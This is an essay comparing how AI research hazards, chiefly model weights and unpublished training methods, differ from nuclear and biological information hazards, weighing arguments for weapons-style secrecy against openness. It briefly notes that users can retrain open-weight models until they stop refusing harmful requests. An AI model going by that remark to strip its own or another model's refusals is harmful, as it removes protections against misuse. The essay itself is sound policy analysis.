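# How AI research hazards differ from nuclear and biological information hazards

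## How bombs, pathogens and AI models are made, and what knowledge each requires

An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information spreads and lets someone cause harm, on purpose or by accident. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, set out the concept and sorted such risks into types. Nuclear weapons scientists and pathogen researchers have dealt with them the longest. The United States kept its work on the atomic bomb secret during the Second World War, and nuclear powers have guarded their weapon designs ever since. Biologists publish most of what they find, but since at least 2001 they have argued over experiments that could help someone turn a disease into a weapon.

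Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face the same question as nuclear and biological researchers about what to publish and what to withhold, and many people want to answer it by following the practices of one of those older fields. Those practices developed around particular technologies, so whether they suit AI depends on what is needed to make a bomb, a pathogen and an AI model, and how much of that is knowledge.

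The research group Convergence Analysis explains in *What are information hazards?* that "hazard" means only a risk of harm, and that information carrying such a risk can still be worth sharing for its benefits. Most of the relevant knowledge in all three fields is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a study of how a virus evades a vaccine helps both people who design better vaccines and people who want to defeat them.

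### Ideas, data and demonstrations

Bostrom distinguishes idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to create a risk because a well-prepared person can work out the details, from data hazards, where the risk comes from the details themselves. He counts demonstrations as idea hazards because they show everyone that something can be done. They deserve separate treatment because they reveal this even if every technical detail stays secret.

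In nuclear science, the dangerous idea was that fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, could power a bomb. A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is dangerous data. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the feasibility of the weapon was one of the most important secrets of the war. Governments hesitated to spend vast sums on a project that might fail, and the bombing of Hiroshima removed that doubt by demonstrating that the weapon worked. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards, although its spies had by then also supplied many of the details.

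Bostrom's example of a dangerous idea in biology is a general method for breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case of dangerous data from 2013. Scientists who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise published the finding but withheld the genetic sequence. A demonstration had caused a much larger dispute two years earlier, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. Even people who never saw the list of mutations learned from the announcement that such a virus was possible.

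In AI, the transformer, the design behind most leading models, is an idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call, according to the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The dangerous data are a finished model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer, are an example of a demonstration, because outsiders could easily see from OpenAI's products that the approach worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests. The timing is consistent with DeepSeek having followed OpenAI's example, though it may already have been on the same path.

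Information that is already public can still do damage when someone draws attention to it. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Lewis and colleagues give the example of al-Qaeda, which started a biological weapons programme after it noticed how much bioterrorism worried the United States. A public argument about whether to suppress a paper can also draw attention to the dangerous information in it.

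Bostrom also sorts hazards by where the harm comes from, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on this distinction. An enemy hazard arises when information strengthens an adversary. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates abilities that cause harm no matter who has them, for instance through accidents or because many different people would abuse them. Keeping a discovery from an adversary addresses an enemy hazard but does little about a development hazard, because the discoverer still has the knowledge and can cause an accident with it.

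### What a bomb takes

A nuclear bomb needs a design and fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). The material is the major technical barrier, and a simple design is easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2001), a foreign policy institute, judged that most states could design an early type of atomic bomb, and noted that American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified sources. A reliable military weapon is harder and takes a technical team with money and special facilities.

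A uranium bomb is difficult to make because only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope it requires, and that isotope is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous industrial effort. Nuclear reactors produce plutonium, which chemists can separate more cheaply, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to design. Ord describes the work as a mixture of "insight", which a few gifted people can supply, and "grind", which takes money and labour. By his figures, the Manhattan Project spent about 8 per cent of its budget on scientific work.

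That small share could still decide the outcome. German scientists measured the properties of graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. They never found the mistake, which left them dependent on heavy water, a rare substance whose main source, a plant in Norway, the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrets about bombs are therefore worth keeping, but a thief who steals a complete blueprint still needs the fissile material. States and terrorist groups alike must produce or steal it, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *Fissile Materials Basics*. Governments can therefore watch the material even when they have lost control of the knowledge.

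### What a pathogen takes

Making a dangerous pathogen requires a sample of it or its genetic sequence, a procedure, and the laboratory skill to carry it out. Locking up samples used to give substantial protection, but it now gives less because machines can synthesise DNA from a written sequence, and the sequences of several of the worst pathogens, including the smallpox virus, have been public for years. Lewis and colleagues conclude that biological information is increasingly a greater security concern than biological material.

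Making a pathogen requires laboratory skill that written instructions don't convey. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, learned by practice and hard to write down, so two people can follow the same protocol and only one of them gets a living virus. Lewis and colleagues compare a biological weapon to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish, and note that this piece may be a technique rather than an experimental result. The danger also depends on who has the information. A finding that is useless to a terrorist with no laboratory can be a serious hazard in the hands of a hostile state.

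A weapon also has to reach its victims. Past weapons programmes struggled to distribute even very lethal toxins, so Lewis and colleagues consider the botulinum finding a possible tool of terror but not a global threat. They worry far more about the 2001 mousepox experiment, because a contagious virus spreads by itself. In that experiment, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations produced a virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and someone might try the same modification on smallpox.

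AI has begun to supply some of the missing skill. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. The study did not test hands-on laboratory work, and some experts think the need for equipment and regulated materials, and the difficulty of the procedures, would still stop most novices.

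### What an AI model takes

Developers train an AI model rather than writing out the rules by which it works. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, images and other data. Then, in pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process this data for weeks or months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, staff refine the model with selected examples and rewards for good answers, and teach it to refuse some harmful requests.

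Making an AI model requires training methods, data, engineers and compute (the chips and running time needed to train and use the model). Together, these cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time.

Training an AI model produces a file of weights, which are arrays of numbers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that anyone who has the weights can copy them and pass them on indefinitely. Someone who steals a bomb blueprint still has to do all the work of making the bomb, but someone who steals a weights file has the finished model. Running it takes chips, but far fewer than training it did. Jason Clinton, as Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he spent almost half his time on "protecting that one file".

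### Algorithmic secrets and model weights

AI companies also hold algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models. Examples include a new network design, a recipe for cleaning data, or a cheap way to improve a model after pre-training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

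Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model immediately. Someone who steals a method needs compute, data and engineers to train a model with it, but can then use it in every later model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their answers. A company that had stolen the technique before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but it could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

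Weights and methods also leak differently. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while a method exists in code, in documents and in the heads of the people who work with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the methods "the blueprints" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that companies must protect methods years before they need to protect weights to the same standard, because they are already developing the methods for much more powerful systems. The comparison to blueprints fits in one respect, since a method, like a bomb design, is useless without other resources, but those resources may or may not be as hard to get as plutonium.

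### Selling access and releasing weights

A developer that wants other people to use its model can sell access or release the weights. If it sells access, the weights stay on machines it controls, and customers use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or shut the service down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out. Customers still see the model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them to give it some of the same abilities, a process called distillation.

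Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer control who uses the model or how, because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. But open weights also let researchers examine the model closely, and let people with little money adapt it to uses the developer would never have served, such as working in a minority language. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code and data, though a skilled researcher can infer some of the methods from the weights.

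The choice matters more because open-weight models are strong. They trail the best closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### The three fields compared

The fields also differ in who does the work and who might misuse it. Ord thinks the atomic bomb has much to teach, but he warns that newer technologies such as AI are not weapons in themselves and that companies and open academic groups may develop them where governments once did. Lewis and colleagues observe that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biology lies between those extremes, and AI may cover the whole range, since a model can help a state and a lone criminal with quite different things. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific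 Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe conclude from differences among fields that nobody should assume one field's publication rules will suit AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger sits | Mainly in fissile material, less in the design | In samples, genetic sequences and the skill to use them | In the weights, and in the methods for training better models |
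| What else someone needs to cause harm | With a design: fissile material, a technical team and a means of delivery | With a sequence: a laboratory, tacit knowledge and, unless the agent is contagious, a way to spread it | With weights: chips to run them. With methods alone: compute, data and engineers |
| Who does the research | Governments and their contractors | Mostly universities and public institutes, which normally publish | Mostly companies, some of which release weights, and universities |
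| Who is to be kept from the knowledge | Other states, and terrorist groups that might obtain material | Hostile states, terrorist groups and reckless individuals | Disputed: rival states, criminals and terrorists, or every developer |

The dispute in the last cell involves four views of how to treat AI research. People who want it guarded like weapons secrets, including Aschenbrenner, see mainly an enemy hazard and would keep the leading companies' methods and weights from rival states. People who reject the comparison reply that AI is a general technology with many ordinary uses, and that openness makes it safer. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that openness lets anyone inspect it. A third group takes biology as its model and would leave most AI research open while controlling the small part that would help most with mass harm. A fourth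 group would withhold AI research from every developer because they see a development hazard no matter who does the research. Their position is close to that of the computer scientist Bill Joy, who in 2000 called for giving up selected lines of research in AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

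## The case for guarding AI research as weapons secrets are guarded

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for guarding AI research as a weapons secret. He expects AI companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, before the end of the decade. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that it will give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The methods and weights behind it would then be America's most important defence secrets, and he wants the country to guard them as closely as the blueprints of its newest bombers and submarines. Someone who doubts his forecast has much less reason to accept such strict security.

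### Why a lead is worth protecting

Aschenbrenner compares the theft of a finished model's weights to the Nazis getting a copy of every bomb made at Los Alamos. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Its owner could run many copies to design a better model, which would design an even better one, in a rapid sequence he calls an intelligence explosion. If China stole such a model, it could start the same process at once, even if its own research had been far behind.

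He thinks the methods need protection even sooner. He estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year. A few years of unpublished improvements could therefore be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, American limits on chip sales make compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese companies. On these figures, a country that restricts chips but lets its methods leak helps its rivals more than it hinders them.

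The argument is also about safety. A developer that is one or two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure a dangerous system is under control, but one that is a month or two ahead probably can't. Guarding secrets would therefore reduce accidents as well as keep power from a rival, provided that the leader uses its lead to work on safety.

Aschenbrenner wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and with the physical security of a military base. Researchers would need security clearances, work in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. No one could run code without a second person's approval. The US National Security Agency or a similar body would keep trying to break in to find weaknesses. He doubts companies can manage this alone, because only a government can vet people so thoroughly or threaten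 them with prison for leaking.

One objection is that these measures would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answers that a company would fall behind if it alone accepted a 10 per cent slowdown, but the country would gain if every company did, because it would have a larger lead with 90 per cent of the progress kept secret than with full-speed progress that China steals immediately. He assumes that the slowdown would be small and that China would otherwise steal everything. If the measures slowed research much more, or if thieves would get only part of it, the benefit to the country is less clear.

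He also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. DeepSeek released its reasoning model in that period, but this is weak evidence for a leak, because the company may have worked out the methods itself.

### Security before speed

American developers often justify moving quickly by saying that they must stay ahead of China. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, replies that companies with weak security can't keep their lead, and that the theft of an automated researcher would erase it just when they needed it for safety work. He concludes that until the companies can resist a state's hackers, "it makes no sense for America to let its labs push the frontier".

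*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) starts from a similar worry. It claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and it considers a government-backed project as the remedy. It cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has recommended a new "Manhattan Project".

Harjas demands more of the companies than Aschenbrenner does. Aschenbrenner accepts that they might come close to superintelligence without adequate security and would then have to choose between going ahead, which would let China get the technology, and waiting, which could make them lose their lead. Harjas would have them wait. If good enough security takes many years, his position amounts to a long halt for the leading developers, and it would not by itself stop a rival from catching up in the meantime.

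### Guarding against terrorists instead of China

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also take nuclear weapons as a model, but they reject the attempt to keep AI secrets from China. They want security strong enough to stop a well-funded terrorist group, or an employee who believes that everyone should have the weights. They consider security that could stop a superpower implausible.

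Part of their reason is the workforce. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a clearance. Removing these people would send their talent abroad, and the company would then have to move everyone else to an isolated site. Together, these steps would set the company back far more than Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent.

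They also think such a project would be dangerous. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later with strikes on data centres. A closed American project would look like an attempt to gain that control. They would rather rivals could see enough of each other's work to know when they have no reason to attack.

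The disagreement is about whether it would be worse for a model's weights to be published or stolen. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that publishing the weights of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a superpower stealing them, because nobody can take back published weights and terrorists are more likely than governments to use a biological weapon. Aschenbrenner thinks theft by China would be a disaster because it would force the United States and China to race with no time for safety. Theft could also spread the model further, since a state that steals it could publish it or fail to guard its own copy.

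### Szilard and the graphite measurements

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence comes from the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In 1933 Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other. Ord recounts that he told few people about the idea and transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret.

When news of fission broke in January 1939, Szilard saw that it might make a chain reaction possible and set out to persuade other physicists to keep quiet. A bad cold delayed him. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each worked out the possibility independently within about a week. Szilard persuaded Fermi with difficulty, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published a paper in March and another in April, the second reporting that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. A week after the second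 paper, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards.

Many scientists disliked the campaign on principle. Edward Teller, who sided with Szilard, recalled Niels Bohr insisting that "secrecy must never be introduced into physics". In the autumn of 1940, Szilard went back to Fermi and asked him not to publish a measurement he had just made of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. The result suggested that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. By Szilard's account, Fermi "really lost his temper", but he eventually agreed.

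In early 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His error left the German programme dependent on scarce heavy water. Aschenbrenner argues that Fermi's figures would have exposed the mistake and that the reliance on heavy water "ultimately doomed" the German bomb.

Ord's history supports the first half of this better than the second. British scientists also mismeasured graphite, and the Americans told them of their error, so outside information could correct it. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result in a leading American journal, *Physical Review*, in 1940, and apparently nobody who needed it noticed. A paper by Fermi might have attracted more attention, though there is no way to know. The Germans also had other problems. They used an inefficient reactor layout until February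 1945 and seem never to have considered using fast neutrons, which a working uranium bomb relies on.

At most, secrecy left Bothe's error uncorrected. If he had measured properly, Fermi's silence would have gained the Allies very little. In May 1940 American physicists worked out that plutonium should be usable in a bomb, and they kept this secret too, on Szilard's advice. German physicists had the same idea by July.

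The graphite case is therefore a single example in which silence may have helped a great deal, because a competitor had made a mistake that was hard to spot on its own. Similarly, an AI company might try a good training method, get poor results because of a bug in its code, and abandon the method unless it read that someone else had made it work. Nobody can count on a rival making such a mistake, but keeping quiet about which methods work would make the mistake last longer.

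### What silence gives away

An enemy can learn from secrecy itself. In 1940 Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American scientists were disappearing from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord isn't sure that the Americans could realistically have avoided this.

In August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a public account of the bomb project meant to separate what scientists could now discuss from what they still had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials deleted the sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two texts sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem mattered.

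Outsiders could tell from the missing names that a programme existed, and from the missing sentence where to look. AI companies have little to lose by revealing that they have a programme, since they publicly announce that they are trying to build extremely capable systems. They can make it harder for outsiders to tell where to look by routinely withholding whole areas of research. Aschenbrenner says that the leading companies have already stopped publishing their advances. Outsiders would still notice if a company suddenly went silent on one topic.

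### The born-secret rule

Szilard had to rely on persuasion, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the US government legal power to control the same kind of information. Most information is public until an official classifies it, whereas nuclear weapons information is Restricted Data under the Act from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

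A person who passes on Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens, as it did in 1979 when *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that the rule could reach AI models. If a model gave a user instructions for a nuclear bomb, it might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it had assembled them entirely from public sources. Officials who suspected this could subpoena the developer to submit its model's outputs for evaluation. If a company keeps its weights private and can filter what the model writes, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. But filters on an open-weight model are easy to remove, so if users could extract the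 information, the weights themselves might be born secret, and publishing them might break the law.

Zhang and Henderson think a developer's defence that it never meant to reveal anything is weaker than it looks. AI companies have publicly warned that their models might soon help people make nuclear and other weapons, and a prosecutor could use those warnings to show that the companies had reason to expect harm. But Zhang and Henderson rely largely on the *Progressive* case, which does not bind other courts, and they cite no ruling that applies the Act to an AI model. A company without access to nuclear secrets also can't easily tell whether its model has reproduced one. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a procedure that small developers can use as well as large ones.

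Even on Zhang and Henderson's reading, the Act covers what a model reveals about nuclear weapons, not the methods used to build it. A born-secret rule for AI research, as Aschenbrenner's view suggests, would need a new law. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people can use models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest that governments may do better to concentrate on later steps towards a weapon.

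### The NSA and AI code-breaking

The US government has moved closest to the weapons model in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were unaffected.

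The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering broad restrictions on such work, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to two anonymous sources, the proposals would require security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research and limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in codes. The agency would also be the first to see any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

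The same sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that the companies had told officials they had not broken the encryption but plausibly could with enough compute, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency.

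Giving the NSA a first look at what AI discovers about codes would resemble the born-secret rule, because the government would have a claim on a private discovery as soon as someone made it. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. But the reported proposals concern discoveries about codes and would not make AI training methods secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the government's authority over such discoveries, but he called encryption a "special case", so his acceptance does not extend to the rest of AI research.

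The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which gives this argument some support, although both had some of the world's best models and a Chinese company might take longer.

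The pause also delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, who said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead it was meant to protect. A clearance rule would force companies to seek exemptions for their foreign experts or keep them off the work, a problem that Hendrycks and his co-authors warned about.

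The government could not keep the whole matter secret. On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies had announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than previously believed, and urged a faster move to the newer standards. Rival states could infer from the warning that there was something to find, but it also gave people who relied on the old encryption more reason to replace it quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their plans to replace their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

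## The case that the weapons comparison misleads

American officials talk about AI as if it were a nuclear project. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds that the nuclear comparison has prevailed over dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, and argues that it is misdirecting policy.

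Critics object mainly that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every part of the economy. Private companies develop it and sell it to ordinary customers. They argue that weapons-style secrecy would deprive many people of something useful without keeping it from determined rivals.

### A technology for ordinary customers

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology matters in world politics mostly because of the bomb. AI will probably be used mostly in business, and many of its military uses will be tasks such as helping commanders make decisions. Civilians therefore lose little when a government hides a bomb design, but hiding a better way of training models could hold back medicine,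 software and much else.

That loss would be smaller if companies could keep selling access to their models while hiding how they made them, as the leading ones largely do now. Customers would still get the models, and it would mainly be competitors and outside researchers who lost out.

Nuclear technology also has a dividing line between civilian and military uses that AI lacks. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe how the United States makes nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for ordinary reactors and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. The line is imperfect because the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But no similar promise would work for AI, because the same model that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

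Companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that they built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. The US government owned the Manhattan Project and could order secrecy, but AI companies have shareholders, lenders and customers. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, considers this the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project, and writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

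Tooze doesn't think being commercial makes AI any safer. He dislikes historical comparisons because they console people. Everyone knows the world survived the nuclear arms race, so anyone who compares AI to it implicitly assumes a tolerable ending. His argument shows why a government would find it hard to slow or close off AI research, not whether it should.

Another difference is that AI companies release their products to the public. Gibbons quotes two experts who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of such a widely usable capability. The harm comes later, when some users misuse it. She does find the comparison helpful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly make a release decision that might eventually harm millions. Strict secrecy would leave even fewer people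 able to question such a decision.

AI Frontiers adds that even a crude, old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas an AI model's value depends on how well it performs. On this view, a leak of AI methods would reduce the leader's advantage but would not create the equivalent of a new nuclear power overnight. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Aschenbrenner's case depends on that possibility. Much of the dispute over secrecy is therefore about how capable AI will become, which can't be settled by looking at the history of nuclear weapons.

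Klyman and Piliero would rather govern what states and companies do with AI than try to restrict access to it. They cite the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting their navies, and a 2015 pledge by the American and Chinese presidents not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The United States later accused China of breaking that pledge, which makes the second example less encouraging. Rules of conduct also do little to stop criminals who never agreed to them. Klyman and Piliero say that preventing misuse of a powerful model once it exists will be nearly impossible, and they want companies to assess the risks in secure facilities before deployment, so someone can reject the weapons comparison without wanting to publish everything.

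### When a scientific secret may be worth keeping

In *Restricted Data*, his history of American nuclear secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein admits that he still doesn't know whether that secrecy works. He is sceptical of secrecy but doesn't rule it out. His remarks over the years suggest that a scientific secret may be worth keeping if other people can't easily rediscover it, making it public would do much more harm than good, and someone can control who gets it.

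Wellerstein's example of rediscovery is laser fusion, an attempt to start nuclear fusion with lasers. On his blog, Restricted Data (2011), he writes that scientists in Germany in the 1970s knew many ideas that the United States still classified. They held off publishing for about ten years, but by then the ideas seemed obvious and they were eager to publish them. Many AI methods could probably be rediscovered too, because several companies with similar chips and similarly trained staff are working on the same problems.

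Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that officials who withhold a small fact about bombs aren't being foolish. Publishing it might slightly help some branch of physics, but in the worst case it might help a terrorist get a weapon, so it makes sense to wait a few years. Publishing a method that makes every AI model cheaper has a much larger benefit, so the case for withholding it is less clear. A new way to break common encryption is closer to the bomb example, although defenders may need to know about it too.

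Wellerstein calls the bomb "the easy case" for control and expects every later technology to be harder. Making nuclear weapons takes uranium, large plants that others can detect and experts of many kinds, and governments fear the weapons enough to go to extremes to stop their spread. In biology, he writes, techniques spread less through journals than through researchers who train students and visit other laboratories. AI methods spread in much the same way. A company has a better chance of controlling a model's weights than the methods behind it, at least until the first copy of the weights gets out.

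Wellerstein generally thinks written secrets are worth less than governments suppose. Countries that tried to build a nuclear bomb seldom succeeded or failed because of what they could read. They needed skilled people and a huge industry. Politics, cost, allies or saboteurs usually decided the result. But he makes an exception for computer viruses, whose written code "is the final technology", since anyone who has the code needs only a computer to run it.

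A file of model weights is much closer to a virus than to a bomb design, so Wellerstein's low opinion of nuclear secrets gives little reason to leave weights unguarded. His view applies better to training methods, which are useless on their own.

He also takes seriously the argument that secrecy could be worthwhile even if it only causes delay. If a missing fact makes a bomb programme slower or more expensive, diplomats have more time to stop it. He says this is hard to prove but not crazy. Aschenbrenner can make the same argument, because he wants a lead of a year or two and doesn't need secrets to last for decades. Critics who show only that AI secrets will get out eventually haven't answered Aschenbrenner. They need to show that the secrets will get out too soon to be useful, or that the burden of keeping them is too great.

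### How temporary secrecy became permanent

Wellerstein thinks Szilard's campaign achieved a surprising amount, though it is usually remembered as a failure because Joliot-Curie published anyway. The campaign led physics journals in the United States, Britain and Denmark to check papers before publication. He told Grace (2014), in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that this voluntary system gradually became official. Physicists first censored themselves, then journals did it for them, then civilian agencies took over, and by 1943 the army was in charge.

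The people who set up the early stages of nuclear secrecy thought they were temporary. Even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war. Instead, officials kept finding new reasons for it. Wellerstein lists several in his reply to reviewers in H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-11* (2023). At first the aim was to stop Nazi scientists from thinking about chain reactions. Later aims were to surprise Japan, stay ahead of the Soviet Union and keep terrorists from getting the bomb.

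Governments can partly undo such a system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a complete list of American nuclear tests in the 1990s, along with the size of the country's stocks of bomb material and most of the classified research on laser fusion and related methods. But this came about half a century after Hiroshima. The pause in AI cryptography research also began as a request and could turn into formal rules. It won't necessarily become permanent, but the nuclear precedent is a reason to set an end date at the start.

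### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, warned President Truman that the country couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. Advocates of open research still rely on this point. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits, and *thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an essay on his argument, explains that the harms are harder to see than the benefits. A secret programme cuts itself off from outside experts who might improve its work or find its mistakes.

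The graphite measurements illustrate this point as well as Aschenbrenner's, because American colleagues corrected the British error, while the Germans had no such colleagues to correct theirs. An AI company that hides its methods may miss a flaw, including a safety flaw, that an outsider would have found. Still, publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the flaw, as the Soviet graphite figures show.

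Secrecy can also damage public debate. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that withholding any single technical detail rarely harms democracy, but that thousands of such decisions together have had a silencing effect. Even scholars assume that too much about a president's power to launch nuclear weapons is secret for them to discuss it, when a lot is public, and they leave the subject to officials with clearances. He believes this contributed to the enormous size of the American stockpile, which most people never knew about. In Hall's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein calls the result a "group think bubble".

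The damage to trust between countries is harder to measure. The historians Sam Lebovic and Kaeten Mistry, reviewing Wellerstein's book for H-Diplo, argue that the attempt to keep the bomb secret helped sour relations with the Soviet Union and encouraged the anti-communist scare at home. It also left a gap between Americans and their government that conspiracy theories filled. But the Soviet Union and the United States had many other reasons to distrust each other, and Wellerstein finds it hard to separate the effects of secrecy from everything else. If a closed American AI project alarmed China, as Hendrycks and his co-authors expect, an agreement on safety would be harder to reach.

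Finally, officials can use secrecy to avoid oversight. Wellerstein writes that officials hid the Manhattan Project partly to keep members of Congress from shutting it down. The law professor Sudha Setty, another of the reviewers, describes a case in which secrecy hid government negligence. Three civilians died when a military plane crashed on a test flight in 1948. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the government said releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading it. The report, declassified in the 1990s, contained evidence that the plane had lacked standard safeguards, but none of the claimed military secrets.

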